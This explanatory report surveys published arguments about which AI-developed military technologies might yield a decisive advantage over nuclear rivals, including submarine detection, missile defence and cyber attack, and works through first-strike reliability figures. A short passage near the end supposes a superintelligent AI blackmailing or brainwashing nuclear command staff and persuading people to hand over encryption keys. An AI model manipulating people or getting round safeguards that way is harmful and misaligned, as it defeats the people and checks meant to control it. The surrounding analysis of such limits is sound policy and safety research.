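# Which Technologies Developed by Advanced AI Could Give a Decisive Military Advantage

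## What a decisive military advantage is, and how AI could produce one

Artificial intelligence can add to a state's military power in two ways. Armed forces can build it into weapons and command posts, where it can fly drones or pick targets out of satellite images. A state can also use AI to invent weapons, sensors and defences. The claim that the first state to build very advanced AI could dominate its rivals rests mostly on this second use. To help a state sink enemy submarines, for example, an AI would have to work out how to find them, and somebody would then have to build the equipment.

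Writers on the subject distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, from superintelligence, which is far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Either would give its owner the equivalent of an enormous research staff. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask what the Allies could have built in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers instead of the one who led the design of the atomic bomb. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence differs from any single new weapon because it would speed up all military innovation. A rival that matched one invention would therefore soon face another.

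AI could also produce an advantage in a more ordinary way, by making engineering cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, because so much of that cost is the pay of people who design, test and certify things. The company accounts he cites support a smaller fall. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI made both free, the companies would still spend a third to a half of what they spend now, on materials, parts and production. A tenfold fall would also require parts to become far cheaper. Pimpale argues that they would, citing star trackers, which satellites use to find their orientation. One can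 cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

### What counts as decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, a summary Katja Grace (2014) wrote for a reading group, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom asked whether one AI project could reach that level and use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

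Whether a military advantage is decisive always depends on the rivals of the day. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopaedia entry, points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy. A state might be able to kill most of its enemies and still be unable to rule them, or to stop them from killing its own people in return.

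Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by Pimpale, counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The two definitions differ on the early Cold War, when for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. The United States may have held a decisive advantage in those years by Bostrom's definition, but not by Pimpale's, since no president was willing to use it. Bostrom's definition is more useful for judging inventions, because evidence about physics, cost and production helps us judge what a state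 could do, but hardly helps us predict what its leaders would choose.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe two levels of possible gains. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. One example is a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and let one state decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition when the rivals have nuclear weapons.

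Subnuclear dominance would still be very valuable. Goldstein and Salib expect that an AGI leader facing intact nuclear arsenals could win proxy wars almost at will, since nuclear states do not credibly threaten nuclear war over such conflicts. If the leader were China, they write, the United States could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. The border between the two grades of dominance is also unclear. A state that suddenly lost its electricity, water and communications might well conclude that its survival was at stake, which is when nuclear weapons are meant to be used. The leader would therefore have subnuclear dominance only while its attacks stayed below the level that its victim considered a threat to its survival.

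### Why nuclear weapons set the bar

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the underlying reasoning in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said that the outcome of a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons or money than on who cares more and will run the greater risk of escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet there are firm limits on what the United States can make Russia do. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but little ability to coerce it on matters it cares about. An AI that made its owner richer, or better armed with conventional weapons, would widen advantages that have so far not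 been enough to make nuclear-armed rivals comply.

Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends on whether the weaker side can still retaliate. A secure second strike is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. How much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement, and the loss of two cities might deter one leader but not another. As long as both sides have a secure second strike, starting a nuclear war is suicidal. A disarming first strike would destroy this ability and leave the victim unable to make a credible threat of retaliation.

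States protect their ability to retaliate by spreading their nuclear weapons across silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. Silos are underground launch tubes in known positions, but only a near-direct hit destroys them, and their missiles can launch quickly. Mobile launchers are large trucks that move missiles between hiding places. Submarines stay hidden under the sea for months. Bombers can leave their bases if warning comes in time. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates the forces of the nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2026. The table gives its figures for four of them, with the counts of Chinese land-based missiles taken from the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

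| State | Land-based long-range missiles | Missile submarines | Bombers | Warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 324, in silos and on mobile launchers | 13 | 60 | 4,400 |
| China | About 350 new silo launchers, some 100 of them loaded; about 140 older missiles in silos and on mobile launchers | In service, with more under construction | Some, with a new air-launched missile | 620 |
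| Britain | None | 4, at least one always on patrol | None | 225 |

Nuclear-armed states divide their warheads differently between land and sea. The United States has roughly 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles, about 970 of them on submarines. Russia has about 890 on land and 700 at sea, and Britain has all of its warheads at sea. American leaders never adopted road-mobile launchers, which Winter-Levy attributes to public alarm at the thought of nuclear weapons on the highway. An invention that exposed submarines would therefore threaten all of Britain's deterrent and most of America's, while Russia would still have its missiles in silos and on trucks. An attacker that missed even one full American submarine would leave 80 to 100 warheads intact, based on the average load that Kristensen and Korda estimate.

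China is a special case because it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the launchers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think it possible that some submarines on patrol carry live warheads, but find no confirmation. They doubt that President Xi Jinping, who has been purging the leaders of the missile forces, would normally hand warheads over to the military. China's ability to retaliate therefore depends partly on having time to load warheads onto missiles, a step that an armed submarine on patrol would not need. This may be changing, as the US Department of Defense believes that China is building the means to launch on warning, that is, to fire before incoming warheads land. The department also reports that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch and alert a command centre within three to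 four minutes.

### Three ways a second strike could fail

Lalwani named three ways one state could undermine another's second strike. Each has its own candidate technologies, meaning inventions that published sources say advanced AI could bring about and that might give a decisive advantage.

The attacker could destroy the defender's nuclear forces before they launch. It would have to know where they all are, which would require sensors and software that track mobile launchers or produce a "transparent ocean", a hypothetical condition in which submerged submarines can be located reliably. The attacker could also block the order to launch by disrupting nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications through which a state orders or withholds nuclear use. Winter-Levy regards AI-assisted cyber attack as the most plausible way for AI to interfere with this system. Finally,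 the attacker could use missile defence to shoot down the missiles after launch.

Partial success at several of these could add up to a serious threat, even if a state fully succeeded at none. Pimpale notes that interceptors might deal with the missiles that a first strike missed. A cyber attack that only delayed the order to fire could give the attacker longer to hunt for launchers. But the combination has to work all at once, on the first attempt, and no one can rehearse it against the real target.

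Lalwani's scheme covers forces, orders and missiles in flight. In an earlier essay, Pimpale writes that deterrence would also weaken if the state facing retaliation could shelter its population, or if its ruler did not care how many citizens died. Neither case depends much on new technology, although cheap construction would make shelters easier to provide.

Atomically precise manufacturing, another candidate, is proposed machinery that would build large objects by placing molecules exactly where a design file specifies. It would not disarm an enemy by itself, but it would let its owner make products such as sensors, interceptors and drones faster and more cheaply than any rival. In this it resembles an extreme form of Pimpale's cheap engineering. Mass-produced autonomous weapons would mainly be useful for winning conventional wars, so they belong under subnuclear dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner,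 a former OpenAI researcher, also imagines billions of tiny drones disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons, which would make them another means of destroying nuclear forces before launch.

Biological weapons kill people but don't destroy missiles. They are much better suited to destroying an enemy than to dominating one. Pimpale gives the example of a germ that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might accept but no democratic government could treat as an option. He lists drones, biology and nanotechnology as possibly sufficient without a disarming strike, yet he also holds that any decisive advantage must somehow defeat retaliation, or the threat of retaliation will deter its use. These two positions are hard to reconcile when the victim has nuclear weapons, because a drone swarm or an epidemic that left the victim's submarines at sea would not remove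 the main obstacle, which is retaliation.

### Building, copying and countering

Whether a technology could give a decisive military advantage depends on whether anyone can build it, how soon, and whether rivals can copy or counter it.

Pimpale's rule of thumb is that an early superintelligence would probably develop the inventions people can already foresee before any others, because the foreseeable ones are easier. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before they existed. This is weak support for the rule, since one success picked in hindsight leaves out the many predicted weapons that never appeared. The rule is still a reason to examine the known candidates closely, and we have no evidence to weigh about inventions nobody can describe.

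Timing matters because a lead has to last long enough to use. According to Winter-Levy, threatened states are vulnerable for a time if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than they can adapt. Pimpale thinks today's AI systems would take months or years to become strongly superintelligent because they need long training, so several projects might advance together with none far ahead. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks could put its owner decades ahead of everyone else.

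A rival can copy a technology or counter it, and writers often confuse the two. Copying it means acquiring it through independent work, espionage or purchase, while countering it means cancelling its effect by other means. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports doubts on both grounds that an AI advantage would last. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, while others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

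Copying a rival's technology tends to require skills close to the rival's own, or good spies, while countering it can be much simpler. Against AI that hunts for mobile launchers, Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles, neither of which requires AI. Copying a rival's drones restores the balance, but copying its submarine detector leaves both sides' submarines exposed, and two powers that could each disarm the other would have good reason to shoot first. Only a counter to the detector would make a state's own submarines safe again.

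Each reply has a weakness. The case for copying rests on the observation, made by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in a contribution to Grace's summary, that new technologies usually spread. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to a small company taking over, but a weaker one to a superpower doing so, because a superpower already commands a large share of the world's research and industry and would need a far smaller multiple. Countering can become too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the state with the missiles wins by building more of them. In Pimpale's illustration, AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, and the defender wins instead.

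Rivals can do neither until they notice that something has changed. If a state filled the ocean with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit, others could see the work under way and would have years to respond. They would see almost no sign of better software for analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals that a state already collects. Winter-Levy thinks a leap in such software could therefore create a longer window of advantage than any construction programme.

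## The published lists of candidate technologies

Most of the inventions in this debate appear in at least one of five lists published between June 2024 and June 2026. The lists were written for different purposes, which shaped what each one includes.

The earliest list is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which urges the United States to reach superintelligence before China does. He names robot armies, drone swarms, hacking that could cripple an enemy's armed forces, and sensors that could find mobile launchers and the quietest submarines. He adds missile defences with thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, new biological weapons, other weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more powerful than today's, and a way to switch off an enemy's nuclear weapons from a distance. He gives most of these a sentence or two and doesn't explain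 how they would work or what they would cost.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided munitions, tank sights and early stealth aircraft. He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 or 30.

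The Gulf War is good evidence that a state can rout a large army without a miraculous weapon, but it tells us little about nuclear rivals because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The coalition's lead also lay in equipment that its soldiers already had and knew how to use. Two or three years of faster research would produce a similar lead only if manufacturing and military training sped up as much as the research did. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up manufacturing, though he concedes that unknown frictions could slow progress. For missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. At that rate three would still get through, which would matter far more if they carried nuclear warheads.

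Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, were more cautious in a paper published in February 2025. A month later Mitre presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). The first of his five problems is the "wonder weapon", which is invented suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military lead. His only example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defences that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. The victim would still have its nuclear missiles, and Mitre describes fairly modest consequences. Such a weapon could upset the military balance "in key theaters", spread dangerous capabilities and speed up the race for AI.

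Mitre's second problem is in some tension with the first. He notes that in military history, adopting a new technology well has tended to matter more than inventing it first. In a video accompanying the testimony, he urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by letting military operators experiment with AI. He was proposing a search and had no findings to report.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their list in the same month, in a single paragraph of a long paper on deterrence. They include some weapons that would leave nuclear deterrence intact, such as next-generation drones and "exotic" electromagnetic pulse devices, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. They also name three advances that could overturn deterrence, which are the transparent ocean, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops all retaliation.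 Another suggestion is a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates elaborate deceptions to mask a state's intentions or capabilities. The list supports their wider argument that rivals would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give one state a monopoly on power. That argument only requires such fears to be reasonable, and the paper gives no physics, costs or dates for the weapons.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from March, start from a broader question: what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade? Their heading is "Highly destructive technologies", so they were looking for inventions that could kill great numbers of people, whether or not anyone could win a war with them. They name four:

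- New biological weapons, which could be worse than the Black Death, the plague that killed between a third and a half of Europe's people.
- Drone swarms. Engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee, and one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar.
- Huge nuclear arsenals, if the world's industry grew by orders of magnitude and states enlarged their stockpiles in proportion.
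- Atomically precise manufacturing, some form of which must be possible because living cells already build things with molecular machines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss missile defence separately, as a possible cause of war. A state with truly effective defences could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival that expected this might attack before the defences were ready.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a calculation to support their starting assumption. They estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario it grows ten-million-fold once AI matches human researchers, which leaves a wide margin for slow experiments and scarce equipment. But the calculation covers research in general, so it doesn't show which inventions the century of progress would include. They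 expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Most weapons need physical tests, so progress on them may speed up less.

### Pimpale's case that known technologies would be enough

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* and the shorter article that followed it in June 2026 present the fullest case, and the one that depends least on future scientific advances. Both concern counterforce, meaning attacks on a rival's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Pimpale, a policy researcher who used to evaluate AI systems, argues that the main technologies for a disarming first strike are already known, including radar satellites, space-based interceptors and more accurate missile guidance. States lack enough of them because they are too expensive and too slow to build, and AI could make them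 cheaper and faster to build by taking over most of the engineering work.

Pimpale sets three conditions for undermining a second strike, close to the three ways Lalwani named. The attacker would have to, at the same time, prevent a launch on warning, neutralise most of the submarines and any mobile launchers on the move, and have missile defences that could cope with whatever survived. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which he estimates might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. This would not make the technical problem easier, but leaders might find such an attack less unthinkable.

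He recalls that Americans have come close to believing such a strike was possible before. A secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new, highly accurate missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The precedent supports his claim that known technology can make such a strike more feasible, but it also shows how much such findings can depend on generous assumptions.

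Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. By then AI can do almost all low-expertise office work and most programming, but it need not be superintelligent. Human engineers still run experiments and do the work that AI does badly. He argues that only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike, because only they combine strong AI industries with large defence budgets, nuclear arsenals and access to chips. He treats Russia only as a possible target.

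The scenario also requires one of the two countries to be well ahead in AI. Pimpale thinks this is fairly likely, though he is very unsure which country would lead. He suspects that AI companies are level today largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change employers, which governments could stop once AI became a matter of national security. An AI that helped to build its successor would then widen any gap. He doesn't specify how large the gap must be, saying only that some technologies would need a very large lead and others perhaps a small one.

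This matters for his best-known estimate, that a leader would need two to five years to break out of mutual deterrence. He counts from the moment a state achieves "a sufficient AI lead", but he never defines how large a lead is sufficient, so no one can say when that period would begin. The estimate is best read as a guess at how long construction would take once engineering had become easy.

A rival that noticed the construction would have those same years to respond. Pimpale grants that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation, but he expects a leader with better AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next. His argument depends on that difference in speed outweighing the rival's natural advantage. Secrecy would delay the rival's response, but a spy could expose the plan, and the leader cannot coerce a rival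 with a capability the rival doesn't know about. Building in the open might make the rival yield without a war, but would give it time to prepare.

Pimpale calls his analysis qualitative because much of the information needed for a full calculation is secret or hard to work out independently. He leaves open whether AI can speed up the production of military hardware on a vast scale. He also acknowledges that, however clever the AI, the speed at which people can run experiments would eventually limit research, and that a first strike would require extraordinary coordination without a single leak. He accepts that a clean disarming strike may never become fully reliable.

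His picture of AI in 2026 is already out of date. He says that year's models can do software tasks that take a person an hour, with 80 per cent accuracy, and he expects models to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s. By December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The mid-2030s may therefore be too late for the software in his scenario, though not necessarily for the hardware, which someone has to build and test. He is more guarded about research. He reports that AI has begun to make discoveries in mathematics and physics, but that most assessments still find it lacking in creativity.

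Pimpale also assumes that Russia would rely on freely available models several years behind the best. At the end of 2026, the best downloadable models are only some months behind. If that continues, a defending country with no AI industry of its own would have far better engineering help than he supposes, and a decisive lead would be harder to gain.

### What the lists have in common

In the table, "yes" means the authors name the invention as a possible source of military advantage or mass destruction, and a dash means it is not on their list.

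| Candidate technology | Aschenbrenner | Mitre | Hendrycks and colleagues | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Supporting role |
| Missile defence | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, as a cause of war | Yes |
| Drones and other autonomous weapons | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Underwater drones, to track submarines |
| Finding submarines | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
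| Finding mobile launchers | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | – | As a terrorist threat | Yes | As the weaker side's last resort |
| New or far more numerous nuclear weapons | Yes | – | – | Yes | As the weaker side's reply |
| More accurate missiles | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Electromagnetic pulse devices | – | – | Yes | – | – |
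| Large-scale deception by AI | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Disabling nuclear weapons remotely | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Inventions nobody has foreseen | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Cyber attack, missile defence and drones each appear on four of the five lists. Technologies for finding submarines and mobile launchers appear on three. Atomically precise manufacturing appears on only one, although Pimpale briefly mentions nanotechnology in a separate essay on decisive advantage.

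This agreement would be stronger evidence if the authors had reached it independently. Mitre's testimony cites none of the other lists and relies on his own paper with Predd, but Pimpale cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and says that the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had discussed many of his factors in 2006 and 2017. The lists share a source in Cold War nuclear strategy. Anyone who asks how a state could escape retaliation will arrive at much the same inventions, with or without AI. The overlap is good evidence that these inventions would matter if they existed, but little evidence about whether AI could produce them.

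Pimpale comes closest to a method for choosing candidates. He starts with the requirements of a disarming strike and looks for technologies that could meet them. This makes his choices easy to check but limits his list to one route to dominance. The other authors don't explain how they picked their candidates or what they left out.

None of these lists gives odds for a particular weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks it "seems likely" that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, while Mitre mostly writes "might" and "could", as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. MacAskill and Moorhouse put roughly even odds on AI improving its own software at an accelerating rate, but that is a forecast about AI rather than a weapon. Without odds for the weapons, readers cannot tell how much weaker a case becomes when it depends on several developments together. If Pimpale's three conditions were independent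 and each had an even chance, all three would come true one time in eight. The real figure could be much lower, or it could be higher because very cheap engineering would help with all three.

Unforeseen inventions are even harder to assess. Aschenbrenner considers them more important than anything he can name. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "unknown unknowns", and recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs nineteen years earlier, so the invention is an example of both successful and failed foresight. Such surprises are possible, but no finding about submarines, interceptors or drones could refute an argument that rests on them, and AI might just as well discover unforeseen countermeasures. Pimpale's argument avoids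 this difficulty because it requires only inventions that people already understand.

### Why a mistaken list could be dangerous

Karl Mueller of RAND notes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that enthusiasts have promised AGI's first owner unstoppable offensive power, invulnerable defences, explosive economic growth and tools to manipulate a rival's politics. He argues that the risk of war depends less on whether these promises are true than on whether leaders believe them. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain unbeatable weapons might attack the rival's data centres, chip factories or researchers while it still could.

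Governments have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The feared weapon was real in both cases, whereas with AI a state might start a war to prevent an invention that physics or cost would have ruled out anyway. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND volume, doubts that AGI could produce a decisive wonder weapon, so he sees less reason for extreme measures to prevent one.

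Governments that believed their deterrents were becoming vulnerable could do damage even without starting a war. Pimpale expects that they would enlarge their arsenals, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning. They could begin years before anyone had finished a new weapon. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the dangers of an all-out race to the expectation that its winner would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making AI industries more resilient, so that a state has less to fear from an attack on its AI industry.

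Mueller does not think a preventive war is the likely outcome. He notes that wars between states are rare and that leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. China might prefer to let American companies make the discoveries and then copy them, in which case sabotage would destroy the work it hoped to copy. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, which seem to carry little risk but can escalate.

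Underestimating a candidate is also risky, because a state might start its countermeasures too late. Many countermeasures, such as extra decoys or better protected computers, threaten nobody, so a state can adopt them on fairly weak evidence. Attacking a rival's laboratories would require far stronger evidence than any of the five lists contains. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that the US government could shape public expectations even if it tried, because companies and individuals who get more attention have strong reasons to promise more to attract investment.

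## Theoretical arguments about a disarming first strike

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy or block nearly every weapon the rival could fire back, and do so very quickly. Several scholars argue that no level of intelligence could guarantee success. Their arguments rest on physics, mathematics and the nature of war, so if they are right, the conclusion holds whatever sensors or missiles an AI might invent.

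In his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon complains that writers who credit AI with any power that physics allows can always think of another threat. For example, if an AI could break into a rival's nuclear command system, the rival could cut the system off from outside networks, but the AI might then brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

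### Limits on any intelligence

Fearon first argues that the laws of physics limit what AI can invent. No AI will invent faster-than-light travel, for example. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which examines how far machine intelligence could go, adds limits on the speed and energy of computation, and notes that building things takes time however intelligent the builder is. These limits are real, but none of them prevents a state from photographing a missile truck or tracking a submarine, so the case against a guaranteed first strike needs other grounds.

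Random choices offer better protection. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even the most intelligent enemy can't deduce the choice before the order goes out. Suppose a mobile launcher can hide in any of ten shelters and its crew draws lots each night. An enemy who can strike only one shelter has a one-in-ten chance of hitting the launcher, no matter how intelligent that enemy is. But drawing lots only protects against prediction. An enemy who photographs the launcher on the road doesn't need to predict its location, and one with ten warheads to spare can hit all ten shelters.

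Fearon also argues that an AI would lack the information to predict how complicated events will turn out. For example, nobody can measure the motion of a hand precisely enough to calculate how a tossed coin will land. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that better instruments would not fully solve the problem, because tiny errors in chaotic systems grow until they ruin the forecast, and perfectly precise measurement seems to be impossible. An attacker can't be certain in advance whether a missile crew will obey a doubtful order or whether a submarine captain will change course. However, an attacker who could watch the submarine continuously would have much less need to predict its course.

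The lack of a full test is harder to overcome. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it every day and fixing what goes wrong, but a disarming strike happens once. The attacker could practise parts of it, for instance by tracking its own submarines or shooting at dummy warheads, but it couldn't test the whole plan against an enemy who was trying to survive. It would have to risk its cities on the results of simulations, and Fearon points out that it would be very difficult to tell whether an AI had made the simulations more accurate or badly misleading.

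Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND took a more general approach in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), discussing limits from physics and from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. They describe the work in its subtitle as a "preliminary framework", and it is better understood as a method of looking for limits than as a proof about nuclear war.

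Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, apply earlier RAND work on such limits to computer security. They imagine two people exchanging messages while a superintelligent AI tries to listen in. The last defence they consider is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, which the two people use once and then discard. No amount of computing can break a message encrypted with one. The AI might still persuade someone to hand over the key, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve its release. They claim only that such defences would slow the AI down, demand more effort from it and make it easier to catch, not that they would be perfect.

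A mathematical limit can therefore be correct and still give no protection if its assumptions don't hold. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers it unlikely that an AI would break such a limit, and more likely that it would find an unexpected way to make the assumptions false. For example, drawing lots protects the launcher crew from prediction only as long as no spy reports the result.

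### Why the strike must be nearly perfect

A disarming strike would have to be very reliable to destroy every weapon in a large arsenal. Suppose a rival has 300 weapons, slightly fewer than Russia's land-based long-range missiles. If each attempt to destroy one has a 99 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. On average, three weapons would survive. To be 95 per cent confident of destroying them all, the attacker would need each attempt to succeed about 99.98 per cent of the time, or fail roughly once in 5,800 attempts.

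Each attempt also succeeds only if every step in it does. The attacker has to find the weapon, pass on its position, aim, arrive in time and destroy it. If each of these five steps works 99.8 per cent of the time, the whole attempt works only 99 per cent of the time.

Attempts are independent when the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. Real failures would often share a cause. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a software error ruins the whole strike, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time. The average success rate is still about 99 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 300 weapons is 96 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the attempts were independent. However, the software error would leave the rival with all 300 weapons, whereas independent failures would leave about three on average.

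Shared causes of failure also limit how much an attacker gains by targeting each weapon twice. If the two attempts were independent and each was 99 per cent reliable, the attacker would have a 97 per cent chance of destroying all the weapons. But if the first warhead misses because the launcher has moved, a second warhead sent to the same place will also miss.

| Assumptions about the 300 weapons | Average chance of stopping each one | Chance of stopping them all |
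|---|---|---|
| One independent attempt at each | 99% | 5% |
| One much more reliable independent attempt at each | 99.983% | 95% |
| Two independent attempts at each | 99.99% | 97% |
| One attempt at each, with a 1% risk that the whole strike fails | 99% | 96% |
| One independent attempt at each, then missile defence that stops 90% of what survives | 99.9% | 74% |

The 5 per cent figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. An attacker's real chances would depend heavily on faults that could make many strikes fail together, such as mistaken intelligence or an early warning that let the defender launch many missiles at once. These are the faults an attacker is least able to discover without a full test.

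The last row of the table reflects Pimpale's point that missile defence could intercept weapons that a first strike missed. If defences stopped 90 per cent of the surviving weapons, the attacker could be 95 per cent confident with a strike that succeeded 99.83 per cent of the time. That allows one failure in about 580 attempts, ten times the rate allowed without defences.

This calculation assumes that each surviving weapon launches a single warhead, which favours the attacker. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of the 80 to 100 warheads on a full American submarine would still let 8 to 10 through. Interceptors can also fail together, since a decoy that works against one may well work against the rest.

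The number of failures a country would tolerate depends partly on its leader. In the simplest case, where each attempt to destroy a weapon is independent and 99 per cent reliable, there is a 42 per cent chance that no more than two weapons survive. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments, and states already at war, might be more willing to accept losses on that scale. Fearon doubts that many leaders would plan a first strike just because the odds had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first.

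### Geist on sensors and decoys

An attacker can't aim at a weapon it hasn't found, and in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist argues that we cannot count on computers, however powerful, to find every one. He was responding to a long-standing hope that they could. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), sets out Geist's two reasons for thinking that more sensors will not be enough.

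One reason is that some of the data will be wrong. Sensors break, analysts make mistakes, and enemies plant false information. To make sense of conflicting reports, a computer needs a theory of which ones to ignore. It can look for more data to support that theory, but the new data may be wrong too.

The other reason is computational complexity. Many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings, and the computer has to work out which one is real. More data rules out some of the possibilities but also adds to the work of comparing them. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power, and the answer is useless if the launchers have moved by the time it arrives.

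A simplified version of the task shows that its difficulty depends on the structure of the problem as well as the number of possibilities. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical launchers, and another photographs them an hour later, after they have all moved. There are more than two billion billion ways to pair up the sightings, but a standard method can find the best pairing quickly. If an analyst has to match three or more sets of photographs at once, however, no known method is guaranteed to find the best match quickly in every case.

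Fearon reads Geist as saying we can be certain that no AI will solve the sensor problem well enough for a complete first strike, perhaps not even with a quantum computer. Fearon himself thinks only that success is unlikely and that nobody could reliably estimate the odds.

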